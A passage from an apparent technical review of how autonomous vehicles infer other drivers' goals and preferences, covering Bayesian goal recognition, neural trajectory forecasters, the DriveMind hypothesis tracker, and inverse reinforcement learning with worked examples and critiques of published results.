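| Reacting to something unseen | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Total | 1.0 | | 0.41 | 1.00 |

Now the car drifts towards the side of its lane nearest the side street. Suppose the chance of this is 0.1 if the driver is yielding, 0.6 if turning and 0.2 if avoiding something unseen. With the posteriors from the first step as priors, the new posteriors are 0.34 for yielding, 0.61 for turning and 0.05 for avoiding something unseen. Turning is now the most likely explanation, but a one-in-three chance of yielding is large enough to affect the ego vehicle's plan.

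Multiplying in this way assumes that, once we know the explanation, knowing the first observation doesn't help us predict the second. Successive video frames break this assumption, because a driver who is braking gently now will almost certainly be braking gently a tenth of a second later. If the ego vehicle counted the same braking twice, the probability of yielding would rise from 0.73 to 0.86 without any new evidence.

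### Working back from the route to the goal

One source of the likelihoods is inverse planning, which assumes that people take a fairly efficient route to where they are going. *Planning as Goal Recognition* (2026) traces the approach to work by Ramirez and Geffner in 2009 and 2010, in which a goal is more likely if the observed actions fit an optimal or nearly optimal plan for reaching it. *Cost-Based Goal Recognition Meets Deep Learning* (2019) explains that someone is probably not going to a place if there was a much shorter way there than the one they are taking.

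Albrecht, Brewitt and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretable Goal-based Prediction and Planning for Autonomous Driving*, apply this to traffic in a system called IGP2. For each nearby car, it takes four steps:

1. It lists possible goals, such as the visible ends of the roads the car could take.
2. For each goal, it searches for the best plan from the place where it first observed the car. It builds plans from a small library of manoeuvres, including following a lane, changing lane, turning, giving way and stopping.
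3. It plans again, this time keeping the path the driver has actually taken and continuing from there as well as possible.
4. It scores both plans for driving time, smoothness, curvature and distance from the car in front, and compares the scores.

If r̂ is the score of the best plan from the start and r̄ is the score of the plan that includes the driver's actual path, the likelihood of that path given the goal is

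L = exp(β(r̄ − r̂)).

If a driver has followed the best route to a goal, r̄ equals r̂ and L is 1. The worse the actual path is than the best one, the closer L gets to zero. The rationality parameter β, which IGP2 sets to 1, controls how quickly L falls. Bayes' rule then combines L with the prior for each goal.

Suppose slowing from 15 to 12 metres per second carries a penalty of 1.5 points for a driver going straight on, who loses time, but only 0.1 for a driver heading for the side street, who has to slow down anyway. The likelihoods are exp(−1.5) ≈ 0.22 and exp(−0.1) ≈ 0.90. With equal priors, the probability that the driver is heading for the side street is 0.80. Because this probability comes from comparing two plans, an engineer can trace it to the fact that braking here would waste time for a driver going straight on.

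This method has difficulty with yielding, because a driver who yields gives up time for someone else's benefit. Albrecht and colleagues handle it with a "stopping goal". In one of their simulated scenes, a car stops short of a queue at a junction and leaves a gap. A driver going through the junction would have no reason to stop there, so most of the probability moves to the stopping goal, and the ego vehicle treats the gap as an opening to merge. The ego vehicle completed the scene in 10.8 seconds on average, compared with 16.8 for a version that always waited for priority traffic to pass.

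However, IGP2 adds the stopping goal only when the other car's speed reaches zero, so it would not recognise that the slowing driver was yielding while the car was still moving at 12 metres per second. It also infers yielding by elimination, so it could mistake a driver who has stopped for a hidden child for one who is yielding. *Interpretable Goal Recognition in the Presence of Occluded Factors for Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) addresses this second problem by inferring goals and hidden objects together. A stop that no goal explains can then raise the estimated probability that something is in the road.

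Albrecht and colleagues also tested a version of IGP2 that planned only for the most likely goal and trajectory. It was slightly faster in two of the four test scenes than the full version, which also planned for less likely goals. But when they changed those two scenes so that the other car slowed and then suddenly accelerated straight ahead, the simpler version had collisions in 2–3% of runs, while the full version had none.

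### Learning how drivers approach a goal

The simulated drivers in these tests chose from the same library of manoeuvres that IGP2 uses to interpret them. IGP2 is less accurate on recordings of real drivers, who are not limited to that library. *Verifiable Goal Recognition for Autonomous Driving with Occlusions* (2022) compares it with OGRIT, a method that also uses Bayes' rule but learns the likelihoods from recorded traffic. OGRIT does this with decision trees, which apply a short series of yes-or-no tests to quantities such as a car's speed, its angle in the lane and its distance from the goal. At three of four German sites, OGRIT gave the driver's true goal a higher average probability than IGP2. A recurrent neural network that received the whole history of these quantities was the most accurate overall.

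OGRIT does better partly because it captures drivers' habits that a calculation of route costs would miss. At one roundabout, drivers rarely left by the road they had come in on. They also rarely took the first exit, since a slip road was quicker. The trees are also readable. In one example, a tree gives an exit a likelihood of 0.0003, mainly because the car has turned sharply right while still more than 35 metres from it.

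Anschel and Keren (2026), in *WoRD*, use a diffusion model to learn whole trajectories towards a goal. A diffusion model is a neural network that turns random noise into realistic examples of its training data. For each candidate goal, the model generates a trajectory that ends there, while a correction pulls it towards the positions observed so far. The method then uses Bayes' rule to calculate each goal's probability from how well its trajectory fits those positions. It assumes that drivers move like the people in the training data, even if they don't take the best route. On recordings of vehicles at roundabouts and pedestrians at junctions, the method continued to give probability to several goals while the path was still compatible with them. The filters and classifiers in the comparison tended to settle on one goal too early.

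### What neural forecasters call an intention

Many neural forecasters use goals without any theory of why people choose them. The Motion Transformer, or MTR, which several later systems extend, has 64 of the clustered "intention points" mentioned earlier for each class of road user. *Transfer Learning Study of Motion Transformer-based Trajectory Predictions* (2024) explains that each point supplies a pair of queries, which are lists of numbers the network uses to look up information about the scene. One query stays fixed and identifies the point. The other starts at the point and moves, layer by layer, to the end of the latest predicted trajectory, gathering details of the nearby road and traffic. The network then returns a trajectory and a probability for each point.

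MTR computes its points without using the map, so many of them are where no driver could be heading. *Dynamic Intent Queries for Motion Transformer-based Trajectory Prediction* uses the map to correct this. *ControlMTR* (2024) instead searches for the lanes a car may legally follow from its current position and spaces the points evenly along them. This makes every point a plausible destination, but leaves no point from which to predict an illegal turn.

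These points are better described as labels for groups of similar trajectories than as human intentions. *MGTR* (2023), another system of this kind, more accurately says that each one represents "an implicit motion mode". In the invented figures for the slowing car, the driver who yields and the driver whose hazard clears end up only six metres apart, so one point could easily represent both, although they slowed for different reasons. A driver whose hazard stays in the road brakes for the same reason as the driver whose hazard clears, but stops at least 30 metres short of the other two and would need a different point.

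Other systems also derive "intention" from motion. *INTENT* computes its intention labels from the observed part of the trajectory. *DRAMA-X* (Godbole, Gao and Tu, 2025) labels pedestrians and cyclists by the direction they moved across the picture, after correcting for the camera's movement. *A Dynamic Scene Interaction Reasoning Framework for Scene-level Lane-Change Intention and Trajectory* (Asamoah, Kyem and colleagues, 2026) labels a driver as intending to change lanes if the car does so within the next four seconds, so a driver who wanted to change lanes but never found a gap is labelled as intending to keep the lane.

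### Do explicit intentions improve forecasts?

Intention labels derived from trajectories contain no information beyond what is in the trajectories. This is the main argument for forecasting trajectories directly, without a variable for the driver's state of mind. A large network can learn any distinctions that help it predict motion, including ones nobody has named, and it avoids the risk of predicting a wrong path because of a wrong label.

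The best argument for manoeuvre labels is that they make training emphasise events that matter but barely affect the network's score. A car on a motorway covers over 100 metres in four seconds, while a lane change moves it less than four metres sideways. Lane changes are also rare. Training only to reduce distance errors therefore puts little weight on predicting them correctly, and a separate penalty for misjudging the manoeuvre increases that weight.

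Girase and colleagues tested this by training their forecaster with and without labels of actions and intentions. The forecaster observes three seconds of motion and predicts the next five. It first samples a goal, then repeatedly predicts each road user's intent and uses that to predict the next position. The table gives the average displacement error in metres:

| Road users | One forecast, without labels | One forecast, with labels | Best of 20, without labels | Best of 20, with labels |
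|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| Moving vehicles | 2.37 | 2.23 | 1.33 | 1.20 |
| Changing lanes | 2.93 | 2.47 | 1.42 | 1.26 |
| Turning | 2.76 | 2.69 | 1.54 | 1.45 |

Forecasts for lane changes improved the most, as expected from the argument about rare events. Their error fell by 16% with one forecast and 11% with twenty. The error for turns fell by only 3% with one forecast, and forecasts for pedestrians did not improve when the model made twenty. Girase and colleagues suggest that the pedestrian labels, such as "moving" and "waiting to cross", are too coarse because they give no direction. Some of the gain may also come from extra input rather than from predicting intentions, because the version with labels received each road user's annotated actions during the three observed seconds.

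Asamoah and colleagues' system, DSiGAT, predicts the path of each car on a motorway and whether it will keep its lane, move left or move right. Using three seconds of motion from recordings of two American motorways, it identified the manoeuvre with 90.1% accuracy on I-80 and 91.0% on US-101. The next-best system reached 87.2% and 88.0%. On I-80, DSiGAT's F1 score for left lane changes rose from 0.89 three seconds before the change to 0.96 just before it.

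DSiGAT's lowest recall for any class is 90.2% on I-80 and 91.3% on US-101, slightly above its stated overall accuracy in both cases. At least one figure in each pair must be wrong, because overall accuracy is an average of the class recalls, weighted by class size, and can't be lower than the lowest of them. The test also leaves out some of the hardest drivers to interpret. Asamoah and colleagues removed vehicles that changed lanes and changed back within five seconds, which excludes drivers who moved over and then changed their minds. They also took their lane-keeping scenes from stretches at least five seconds away from any lane change.

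The evidence that intentions improve DSiGAT's predicted paths is weaker still. Linking the predicted manoeuvre to the predicted path raised the average F1 from 0.857 to 0.886, but F1 here measures how well the system recognises manoeuvres. Asamoah and colleagues do not report the path error without this link. On I-80, DSiGAT's error four seconds ahead was 1.34 metres, compared with 2.14 metres for GRIP++, an older network that represents the traffic as a graph and predicts no manoeuvres. The two systems differ in too many ways to credit the intentions with the improvement. GRIP++ also had a much smaller error than an older method that does model manoeuvres (4.32 metres).

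DSiGAT can also predict a path that no driver would choose, because it predicts one path for each of the three manoeuvres and averages them, weighted by their probabilities. If keeping the lane and moving left each have a probability of 0.5 and the lanes are 3.6 metres wide, the average path ends 1.8 metres to the left, on the lane marking. Averaging keeps the expected squared error low, but the two separate paths would be more useful to a planner.

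The Waymo and Argoverse benchmarks don't settle the dispute. Their leading results, such as those of Zhou and colleagues, are for the best of several predicted trajectories. Anschel and Keren argue that such benchmark measures, including Brier-minFDE, do not penalise a forecaster for committing to the wrong goal too early. This is slightly too strong, because Brier-minFDE adds a penalty of up to one point when the forecaster gave the best trajectory a low probability, but a forecaster could still give nearly all its probability to the wrong exit and receive only that penalty. The 2025 survey by Wang and colleagues adds that these benchmarks test prediction in isolation, and that better prediction does not necessarily make the car drive better.

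### DriveMind and competing explanations

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DriveMind*, did measure driving. They start from the same puzzle of the slowing vehicle, and argue that existing systems based on language models choose one explanation too soon. DriveMind instead maintains four written hypotheses about the scene. About twice a second, a small vision-language model updates them:

1. For each hypothesis, the model receives the new camera image, the previous version of the hypothesis and the car's last action. It writes a new version in one or two sentences and adds a manoeuvre for the ego vehicle: stop, decelerate, go straight or change lane.
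2. The model rates each new hypothesis from 1 to 10 against the image, and the system converts the rating to a score between 0 and 1.
3. The system multiplies each hypothesis's old weight by exp(score / c), where the constant c controls how much a difference in scores matters. It then rescales the weights so that they add up to one.
4. If one hypothesis has taken most of the weight, the system draws a new set of four in proportion to the weights. The model rewrites any near-duplicates to cover a different possibility, and all four start again with equal weights.

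A faster controller, running about ten times a second, turns a weighted blend of the hypotheses into a path for the car.

The third step has the form of Bayes' rule, with the exponential of the score in place of the likelihood. But the score is a rating out of ten, not the probability of seeing the image if the hypothesis is true, and Shi and colleagues state that the weights are not calibrated probabilities. Repeated updates make this worse. If two hypotheses start with equal weights and score 0.8 and 0.6 at every update, with c set to 0.5 for illustration, the higher-scoring one has a weight of 0.60 after one update and 0.88 after five, even if nothing in the scene has changed. The model is also told to rate how well each hypothesis fits "what the ego vehicle should do now", so a high score may reflect sensible advice more than a correct reading of the other driver.

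Shi and colleagues tested DriveMind on Bench2Drive, a set of 220 simulated routes, each about 150 metres long. The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for each offence. A car that finishes the route but hits another vehicle once scores 60. For comparison, they ran the same system with a single interpretation of the current image and no memory of earlier ones:

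| Measure | One interpretation | Four tracked hypotheses |
|---|---|---|
| Driving score | 68.50 | 81.37 |
| Success, all routes | 41.4% | 54.1% |
| Success at give-way | 30% | 70% |
| Success at overtaking | 58% | 91% |
| Success at merging | 31% | 41% |
| Success at emergency braking | 32% | 52% |
| Success with traffic signs | 34% | 37% |

The gains are largest where the car has to deal with other road users and smallest where it has to obey signs, which fits the idea that tracking several explanations helps in ambiguous situations. However, the give-way result probably comes from very few routes. Every system compared scored a multiple of 10% on giving way, as one would expect from a test with ten routes. At junctions with traffic lights, the share of routes completed without an offence fell from 12% to 4%, although the driving score rose from 58.8 to 64.6.

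It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from considering several explanations. With two hypotheses, one for going straight and one for stopping, the driving score was only 70.0. Most of the gain came with four hypotheses, when the system also started with ones for decelerating and changing lane. The car may have driven better largely because slowing down was now an option. Its efficiency score fell from 135 to 115, which would fit more cautious driving.

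On NAVSIM, a benchmark built from recorded drives in which other road users don't react to the car, the score rose from 78.2 to 81.0, still below the 84.0 of TransFuser, an earlier system without a language model. Shi and colleagues suggest that tracking hypotheses helps less here because an early mistake cannot affect what happens next. When they added the method to other driving models, the results were unstable.

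DriveMind tracks the ego vehicle's own belief. A hypothesis may include another driver yielding, but it ends in a manoeuvre for the ego vehicle, and training compares that manoeuvre with an expert autopilot's. Shi and colleagues leave hypotheses about other road users' intentions to future work. They showed that the car drove better, but did not test whether it correctly inferred why another driver had slowed.

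### What goal inference assumes

All these methods assume that the driver is heading for one of a list of possible goals. Someone looking for a parking space may have no fixed destination, but Bayes' rule will still share all the probability among the exits on the list. The posteriors don't show how poorly those exits fit the driver's motion. Likelihoods of 0.02 and 0.01 produce the same posteriors as 0.6 and 0.3, because the rule rescales the results to sum to 1. *Verifiable Goal Recognition for Autonomous Driving with Occlusions* suggests checking the likelihoods before rescaling and declaring the goal "unknown" if all of them are low.

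Goal inference also assumes that people pursue their goals reasonably directly. IGP2 assumes a nearly optimal plan, so a driver who misses a turning and doubles back will seem to be going somewhere else. Anschel and Keren assume only that a driver approaches the goal much as earlier drivers did, but they train their method in the same place they use it. Both methods also assume that people move as they would if the observer were absent. This is reasonable when the observer is a camera above a junction, but not when it is a car signalling to merge. If a driver in the next lane slows to let the ego vehicle in, that driver is responding to the ego vehicle's signal, and the braking brings them no closer to any destination on the map.

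## Preferences written as reward functions

Yielding makes sense if the slowing driver cares about something besides arriving quickly, such as keeping a comfortable gap or sparing another person a hard stop. Such a preference lasts longer than the intention to yield, which ends once the ego vehicle has moved over. It should also affect how the driver joins a roundabout or follows a lorry, even if nobody has yet observed that driver in those situations.

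Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function, a formula that represents a driver's preferences, from recorded driving. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) explains that this suits driving because people trade speed against comfort, safety and social norms in complicated ways that engineers would otherwise have to specify by hand.

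### From features to probabilities

Ziebart and colleagues introduced the most widely used version, maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, in 2008. It has four steps:

1. Describe each trajectory with a few numbers, called features. Huang, Wu and Lv (2020), in *Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use speed, acceleration, jerk (how abruptly the acceleration changes) and the time gaps to the cars in front and behind. Another feature adds up the braking that the trajectory would force on other drivers.
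2. Multiply each feature f by a weight θ and add up the results to get the reward, R = θ₁f₁ + θ₂f₂ + … A positive weight means that the driver likes more of that feature.
3. Turn rewards into probabilities with P = exp(R) / Z. The normalising sum Z adds up exp(R) over every trajectory the driver could have taken, so that the probabilities add up to one.
4. Adjust the weights until the average features that the model predicts match the averages in the recordings.

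The exponential in step 3 follows from the matching in step 4. Many probability distributions would reproduce the recorded averages. The method chooses the one with the highest entropy, −Σ p log p, which is the most evenly spread and so adds no further assumptions about the driver. To find it, we maximise the entropy with one multiplier θ for each average that has to match, and a constant c to make the probabilities add up to one. Setting the derivative to zero for each trajectory gives

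−log p − 1 + θ₁f₁ + θ₂f₂ + … + c = 0.

Solving for p gives exp(R) times a constant, and that constant is 1/Z. The multipliers are the weights in the reward.

Step 4 also has a simple form. The log-probability of a recorded trajectory is R − log Z, and its slope with respect to any one weight is

(recorded value of the feature) − (average value that the model predicts).

If drivers force less braking on others than the model predicts, the slope is negative and the weight on forced braking goes down. The predicted and recorded averages match when the slopes, averaged over all the recordings, reach zero.

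### Merging ahead or behind

Suppose a driver on a slip road can merge either ahead of a car in the next lane or behind it. We describe each option by the driver's progress and by the braking it forces on the other car, both scaled from 0 to 1. The starting weights are 2 for progress and −2 for forced braking:

| Option | Progress | Forced braking | Reward | exp(reward) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
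| Ahead | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2 − 2 = 0 | 1.00 | 0.27 |
| Behind | 0.5 | 0.0 | 1 − 0 = 1 | 2.72 | 0.73 |

Here Z is 1.00 + 2.72 = 3.72, and dividing each exponential by Z gives the probabilities.

Now suppose that the recordings show this driver merging ahead in six out of ten such situations. The recorded averages are 0.6 × 1.0 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.80 for progress and 0.60 for forced braking. The model predicts 0.27 × 1.0 + 0.73 × 0.5 ≈ 0.63 and 0.27. With a step size of 1, the update adds each difference to its weight:

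- progress: 2 + (0.80 − 0.63) = 2.17
- forced braking: −2 + (0.60 − 0.27) = −1.67

The probability of merging ahead rises from 0.27 to 0.36. Further updates raise it to 0.60, with weights of about 2.56 and −0.88. This driver minds making others brake, but less than the starting weights implied.

The weights also give a prediction for a merge that the recordings don't contain. If the gap is larger and merging ahead would force only half as much braking, the rewards are 2.12 and 1.28, and the probability of merging ahead is 0.70. We could not have predicted this from the count of six merges in ten alone. Other pairs of weights would fit the same count but give different probabilities here, because different preferences can explain the same driving.

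### Everything the driver could have done

With two options, Z can be calculated in one line, but real drivers steer and change speed continuously. Even if a driver could choose only among 15 combinations of steering and pedal every tenth of a second, there would be 15⁵⁰ possible trajectories over five seconds, a number with 59 digits. Z is a sum over all of them, and it changes whenever the weights change.

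A common solution is to replace the full sum with a sum over a few dozen plausible candidates. Huang and colleagues combine up to 11 target speeds, from 5 m/s below the current speed to 5 m/s above it, with three choices of lane. They draw a smooth five-second curve to each target, which gives at most 33 candidates. A simulator computes each candidate's features, including how hard the cars behind would brake. The features don't depend on the weights, so the simulator needs to run only once per candidate.

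The choice of candidates can distort the result. If 20 of 30 candidates are nearly identical examples of gentle braking, gentle braking gets a large share of the probability even when its reward is ordinary. *Efficient Sampling-Based Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Application to Autonomous Driving* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2020) therefore resamples the candidates to spread them more evenly across the range of features.

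They tested this on the INTERACTION dataset, a collection of recordings from several countries in which drivers have to negotiate with each other. One test used 113 trajectories of cars crossing a roundabout freely, 80 for training and 33 for testing. The other used 233 pairs of cars, one entering a roundabout and one already on it, with 150 pairs for training. Wu and colleagues also tried the learned rewards on roads with a different layout. The table gives the average distance in metres between the predicted and actual trajectories:

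| How the method handles Z | Driving freely, same place | Driving freely, new place | Merging, same place | Merging, new place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled candidates | 0.21 | 0.74 | 0.066 | 0.072 |
| Only the best trajectory | 0.29 | 0.89 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Approximation around the recorded trajectory | 0.23 | 0.90 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| Samples from a neural network, with no hand-picked features | 3.73 | 46.70 | 1.53 | 4.69 |

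Sampling was also the fastest method to train, taking five or six minutes, compared with 21 to 30 hours for the method that searches for the best trajectory. The neural network had very little data to learn from, so its result is weak evidence about larger networks. In a new place, the reward still worked well for merging, but the error for free driving more than tripled.

These errors are much smaller than those of ordinary forecasters, partly because the method doesn't have to work out where the driver is heading. Its candidate trajectories have the same start and goal as the recorded one.

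A learned weight describes how drivers choose among the candidate paths, so a different set of candidates could produce different weights. For merging, acceleration along the road had a weight of 1, while the two features for distance from the other car had weights of 0.007 and 0.022. Drivers probably care more about collisions than those two small weights suggest. The sampler had already removed paths that would hit something, so the weights didn't have to penalise them.

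### One reward per driver or one for everyone

Wu and colleagues learned a single reward for all drivers, while Huang and colleagues tested whether drivers differ enough to need their own. They used 15 minutes of morning traffic on a 640-metre stretch of Highway 101 from NGSIM, a US government collection of vehicle tracks. From nearly 3,000 vehicles they picked 100, half of which changed lanes, and cut each track into 50 five-second clips. They trained a personal reward for each driver on 35 clips and tested it on the other 15. They also trained one shared reward on 150 clips from 20 vehicles.

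The measure of error was the distance, after five seconds, between the car's actual position and the closest of the model's three most probable trajectories:

| Model | Average error |
|---|---|
| Personal reward | 2.07 m |
| Shared reward | 2.68 m |
| Standard rules for following and changing lanes | 4.50 m |
| Constant velocity | 4.99 m |

The last two models made only one prediction each, so the scoring favoured the reward models. The comparison between personal and shared rewards is fairer in that respect, but its test clips overlap with its training clips. Each track lasts only 50 to 70 seconds, so 50 evenly spaced clips start about a second apart, and most test clips share about four of their five seconds with a clip used to train the same driver's reward. This probably makes the personal rewards look better than they are, and it means the test can't show whether a driver's preferences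 carry over to unfamiliar situations.

The simulator also replayed the other vehicles' recorded movements unless the candidate got in their way, and no car on the road would have that information. When Huang and colleagues replaced the recordings with forecasts, the errors were 2.32 metres for the personal rewards and 2.72 for the shared one, and the advantage of the personal rewards shrank by about a third. An ego vehicle would also rarely record enough of a passing driver to fill 35 clips.

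The rewards are easy to interpret. One driver's weights favoured speed over comfort and penalised slowing other people down. The model gave overtaking on the right a probability of nearly 75%, because overtaking on the left would have forced another car to brake, and the driver did go right. Many drivers seem to consider the inconvenience they cause others. Across all 100 drivers, removing the feature for forced braking raised the error from 2.07 to 2.20 metres with personal rewards and from 2.68 to 3.41 metres with the shared one.

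*Learning Side-by-Side Navigation for Personal Mobility Vehicles from Human Drivers* (2026) reports a cleaner test of whether a shared reward works for new people, although the vehicles were not cars. The data are 900 recorded moments from ten pairs of people driving side by side. The study fits the weights ten times, leaving out a different pair each time, and uses them to rank the candidate movements for that pair. On a scale where 1 is the top of the ranking and 0.5 is chance, the movement the driver actually chose scored 0.90 on average and 0.85 for the worst pair. The drivers' preferences in this task were evidently similar enough for one set of weights to be useful.

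### Rewards from neural networks

A short list of features can't describe everything that matters on a city street. *GoIRL* (Pei, Shi and colleagues, 2025) uses a neural network instead. The network gives a reward to each cell in a 25-by-25 grid around the car, based on the map, the surrounding traffic and the car's recent motion. From any cell, the modelled car can move to one of eight neighbours or stop. With so few choices, a computer can work through the possible paths step by step instead of relying on hand-made candidates. The system then samples 600 paths, converts them to smooth trajectories and groups these into a few predictions.

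GoIRL competes well with forecasters that learn trajectories directly. On the first version of Argoverse, with six guesses and a three-second forecast, its minFDE was 1.17 metres, compared with 1.22 for DSP, the conventional forecaster that Pei and colleagues use as their baseline. On nuScenes, another large set of city recordings, its minADE with five guesses was 0.86 metres, compared with 1.45 for an older reward-based method. The reward's contribution is harder to judge, because Pei and colleagues removed parts of the system one at a time, but only parts that come after the reward.

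Another test was whether the reward adapts to a change in the road. In recorded scenes, a patch of open road was relabelled as undrivable. GoIRL's predictions switched to a route that was still open, while DSP's continued through the blocked patch. The switch is what one would hope for from a reward, but the evidence is a set of example scenes, with no count of how often it works.

A reward for each cell also reveals less about the driver than a weight on a named feature does. High rewards along a left turn mean that this car will probably turn left, but the ego vehicle can't infer from them whether the driver likes large gaps or would give way at the next junction. A follow-up paper, *Foresight in Motion* (Pei, Shi and colleagues, 2025), calls the sampled paths through the grid "intentions", which is a more accurate term than "preferences".

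### How much a driver cares about others

Whether the slowing driver yields depends partly on how much the ego vehicle's interests matter to them. *Characterizing Lane-Changing Behavior in Mixed Traffic* (2025) describes lane changes as social dilemmas, in which cooperation makes traffic safer but lets aggressive drivers take advantage of the cooperative ones. Psychologists measure how people weigh such interests with social value orientation, an angle φ that sets the balance between a person's own reward and someone else's:

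U = cos φ × (own reward) + sin φ × (other's reward).

At φ = 0° only the driver's own reward counts, at 45° both people's rewards count equally, and at 90° only the other person's reward counts. A negative angle describes a competitive driver, who gains from the other person's loss.

Suppose the slowing driver's own reward is 5 for passing and 3 for yielding, while the ego vehicle's is 1 if the driver passes and 5 if the driver yields. Putting U in place of R in the exponential rule gives:

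| φ | U for passing | U for yielding | Probability of yielding |
|---|---|---|---|
| −45° (competitive) | 2.83 | −1.41 | 0.01 |
| 0° (egoistic) | 5.00 | 3.00 | 0.12 |
| 45° (prosocial) | 4.24 | 5.66 | 0.80 |
| 90° (altruistic) | 1.00 | 5.00 | 0.98 |

Yielding lowers the driver's reward by 2 and raises the ego vehicle's by 4, so it becomes the better choice when 4 sin φ is greater than 2 cos φ, or when φ is above about 27°. The rewards are the same in every row.

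In *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019) brought this measure into automated driving. They used inverse reinforcement learning to learn the reward functions from NGSIM data and treated each encounter as a game. For a given φ, they solved for a Nash equilibrium, a set of plans in which no driver would gain by changing only their own. They estimated φ by finding the value whose predicted trajectory was closest to the driver's actual one.

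The test used 92 recorded merges and a baseline model in which drivers treat each other as moving obstacles. Relative to this baseline, the mean squared position error fell by 5% when the merge was modeled as a game between self-interested drivers, by 18% with the best fixed φ for each merge, and by 25% when φ could change during the merge. Because the errors are squared, the 25% reduction corresponds to about 13% in distance.

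φ works best when it can change, which makes it hard to interpret as a lasting preference. In one recorded merge, the driver in the target lane looked egoistic at two seconds and left too small a gap. By five seconds, the driver had dropped back and looked more prosocial. After the other car merged, the driver closed the gap and looked egoistic again. An angle that changes within seconds resembles an intention to yield. Schwarting and colleagues also found that merging drivers were more competitive than the others, but this may be due more to their lane ending than to their personalities.

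An ego vehicle may also learn φ late. In a simulated merge, the estimate was imprecise until the two cars strongly affected each other, and it drifted off again afterwards. *An Evolutionary Game-Theoretic Merging Decision-Making Considering Social Acceptance for Autonomous Driving* (2025) makes the related criticism that estimating driving style by inverse reinforcement learning relies on a vehicle's past trajectory and misses its live interaction with the ego vehicle.

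Wang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Socially-Aware Autonomous Driving*, use φ to infer whether a driver in the next lane will yield to an automated car that wants to change lanes. They calculate φ without learning a reward, as the angle whose tangent is the distance the automated car has just covered divided by the distance the other car has covered. If both cars travel at 15 m/s, φ is 45°. If the other driver slows to 12 m/s, it rises to 51°. A higher φ counts as more prosocial, even if the driver braked for another reason, such as a child hidden from the automated car.

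Their model combines φ with the relative speed, acceleration and distance of the two cars, and uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of yielding. It treats the four quantities as independent once the intention is known. But φ and relative speed both come from the same two speeds, so the model partly counts the same evidence twice. The training data are 36 lane changes from NGSIM, 16 with yielding and 20 with passing. Wang and colleagues labelled these partly by looking at φ, which may make φ look more informative than it is.

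They then gave the estimated probability to a car that learned to change lanes by trial and error in a simulator, where the surrounding cars follow standard traffic rules of motion. Over 5,000 test runs, the car crashed in 7.5% and completed 92% of its lane changes. A car trained the same way without the estimate crashed in 16.7% and completed 83%. Wang and colleagues do not report how often the estimate correctly identified a human driver who was going to yield.

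### Missing features, changing weights and short foresight

Inverse reinforcement learning can explain behaviour only in terms of the features it is given. Suppose those features include progress but nothing about other people. A driver who often gives way will then get a negative weight on progress, and the model will predict that the driver goes slowly even on an empty road. The model might still fit the recorded merges well, and the error would appear only in new situations, where the reward function was supposed to be most useful.

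The weights also have to stay the same across the recordings that the method learns from, which Huang and colleagues acknowledge may not be true in practice. A reward shared by several drivers averages over their differences. If half of them always merge ahead and half always merge behind, the shared reward will give each option a probability of 0.5, which is wrong for every driver.

The exponential rule assumes that drivers choose options with higher reward more often. The rationality parameter β, which multiplies the reward in the exponential, controls how much more often, and Wu and colleagues set it to 1 for everyone. Standard methods also assume that people add up the reward over the whole future before they act. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) relaxed this assumption in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* by letting how far ahead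 the modelled person looks vary with the situation. They used recordings of 52 people playing a road-crossing game and 47 playing a motorway overtaking game.

In scenes the model had not trained on, variable foresight raised the share of correctly predicted actions from 55% to 65% for crossing and from 63% to 72% for overtaking. The players were the same in training and testing, and a crash in a game has little consequence, so the size of the gain may not carry over to real roads. Still, the result is a reason to be cautious about learned weights, because a driver who brakes late and hard may dislike gentle braking or may not have been looking far enough ahead.

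## Why the same behaviour fits different preferences

The doubt about what late, hard braking reveals applies to every attempt to infer preferences from behaviour. The argument has four steps:

1. What drivers do depends on their preferences, but also on their beliefs, abilities and errors.
2. A recording shows only what they did.
3. Different combinations of preferences, beliefs, abilities and errors can produce the same driving.
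4. A recording therefore reveals a driver's preferences only if we assume something about the rest.

A driver who slows down may want to give the ego vehicle room, may want to stay ahead but think the ego vehicle is already moving over, or may have eased off the accelerator while reaching for a phone. The car slows in the same way in all three cases, but the driver prefers to yield only in the first.

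Most driver models link behaviour to preferences by assuming some form of rationality. In their 2022 review of social driving, Wang and colleagues include this assumption in their definition of social interaction, in which drivers "are rationally seeking to maximize their utility".

### Strong preferences or consistent choices

The exponential rule expresses the usual assumption, called noisy rationality, with β as the measure of how consistently people choose the better option. If d is the reward for yielding minus the reward for passing, the rule gives

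P(yield) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × d)).

Very different drivers can have the same probability of yielding:

| Difference in reward, d | β | β × d | Probability of yielding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 73% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 1 | 73% |
| −1 | −1 | 1 | 73% |

Researchers can estimate the product β × d from recordings, but not β and d separately. A driver who yields 73% of the time may have a weak preference for yielding and choose consistently, or have a strong preference and choose erratically. The driver in the last row would rather pass, but usually picks the option they like less. Researchers normally exclude this case by assuming that β isn't negative, but they can't confirm that assumption from recordings.

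Setting β to 1 for everyone, as Wu and colleagues did, is harmless as long as each driver's consistency stays the same, because it only fixes the unit of reward. It becomes a problem when consistency changes. If everyone has more time to think at a quieter junction and chooses with β = 1, two drivers whose earlier driving did not distinguish them can behave differently. A driver with a reward difference of 1 will still yield 73% of the time, but one with a difference of 2 will now yield 88% of the time.

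### Rewards that explain any behaviour

Preferences remain ambiguous even if drivers never make mistakes. In 2000, Ng and Russell worked out which rewards make a given behaviour optimal. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, state the condition as

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a.

Here R lists the reward for each situation, P_π gives the chances of moving between situations when the driver behaves as observed, and P_a gives those chances if the driver takes action a instead. I is the identity matrix, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The condition means that no other action would have led to more reward in the long run. A reward of zero everywhere always satisfies it, because every action then leads to the same total reward.

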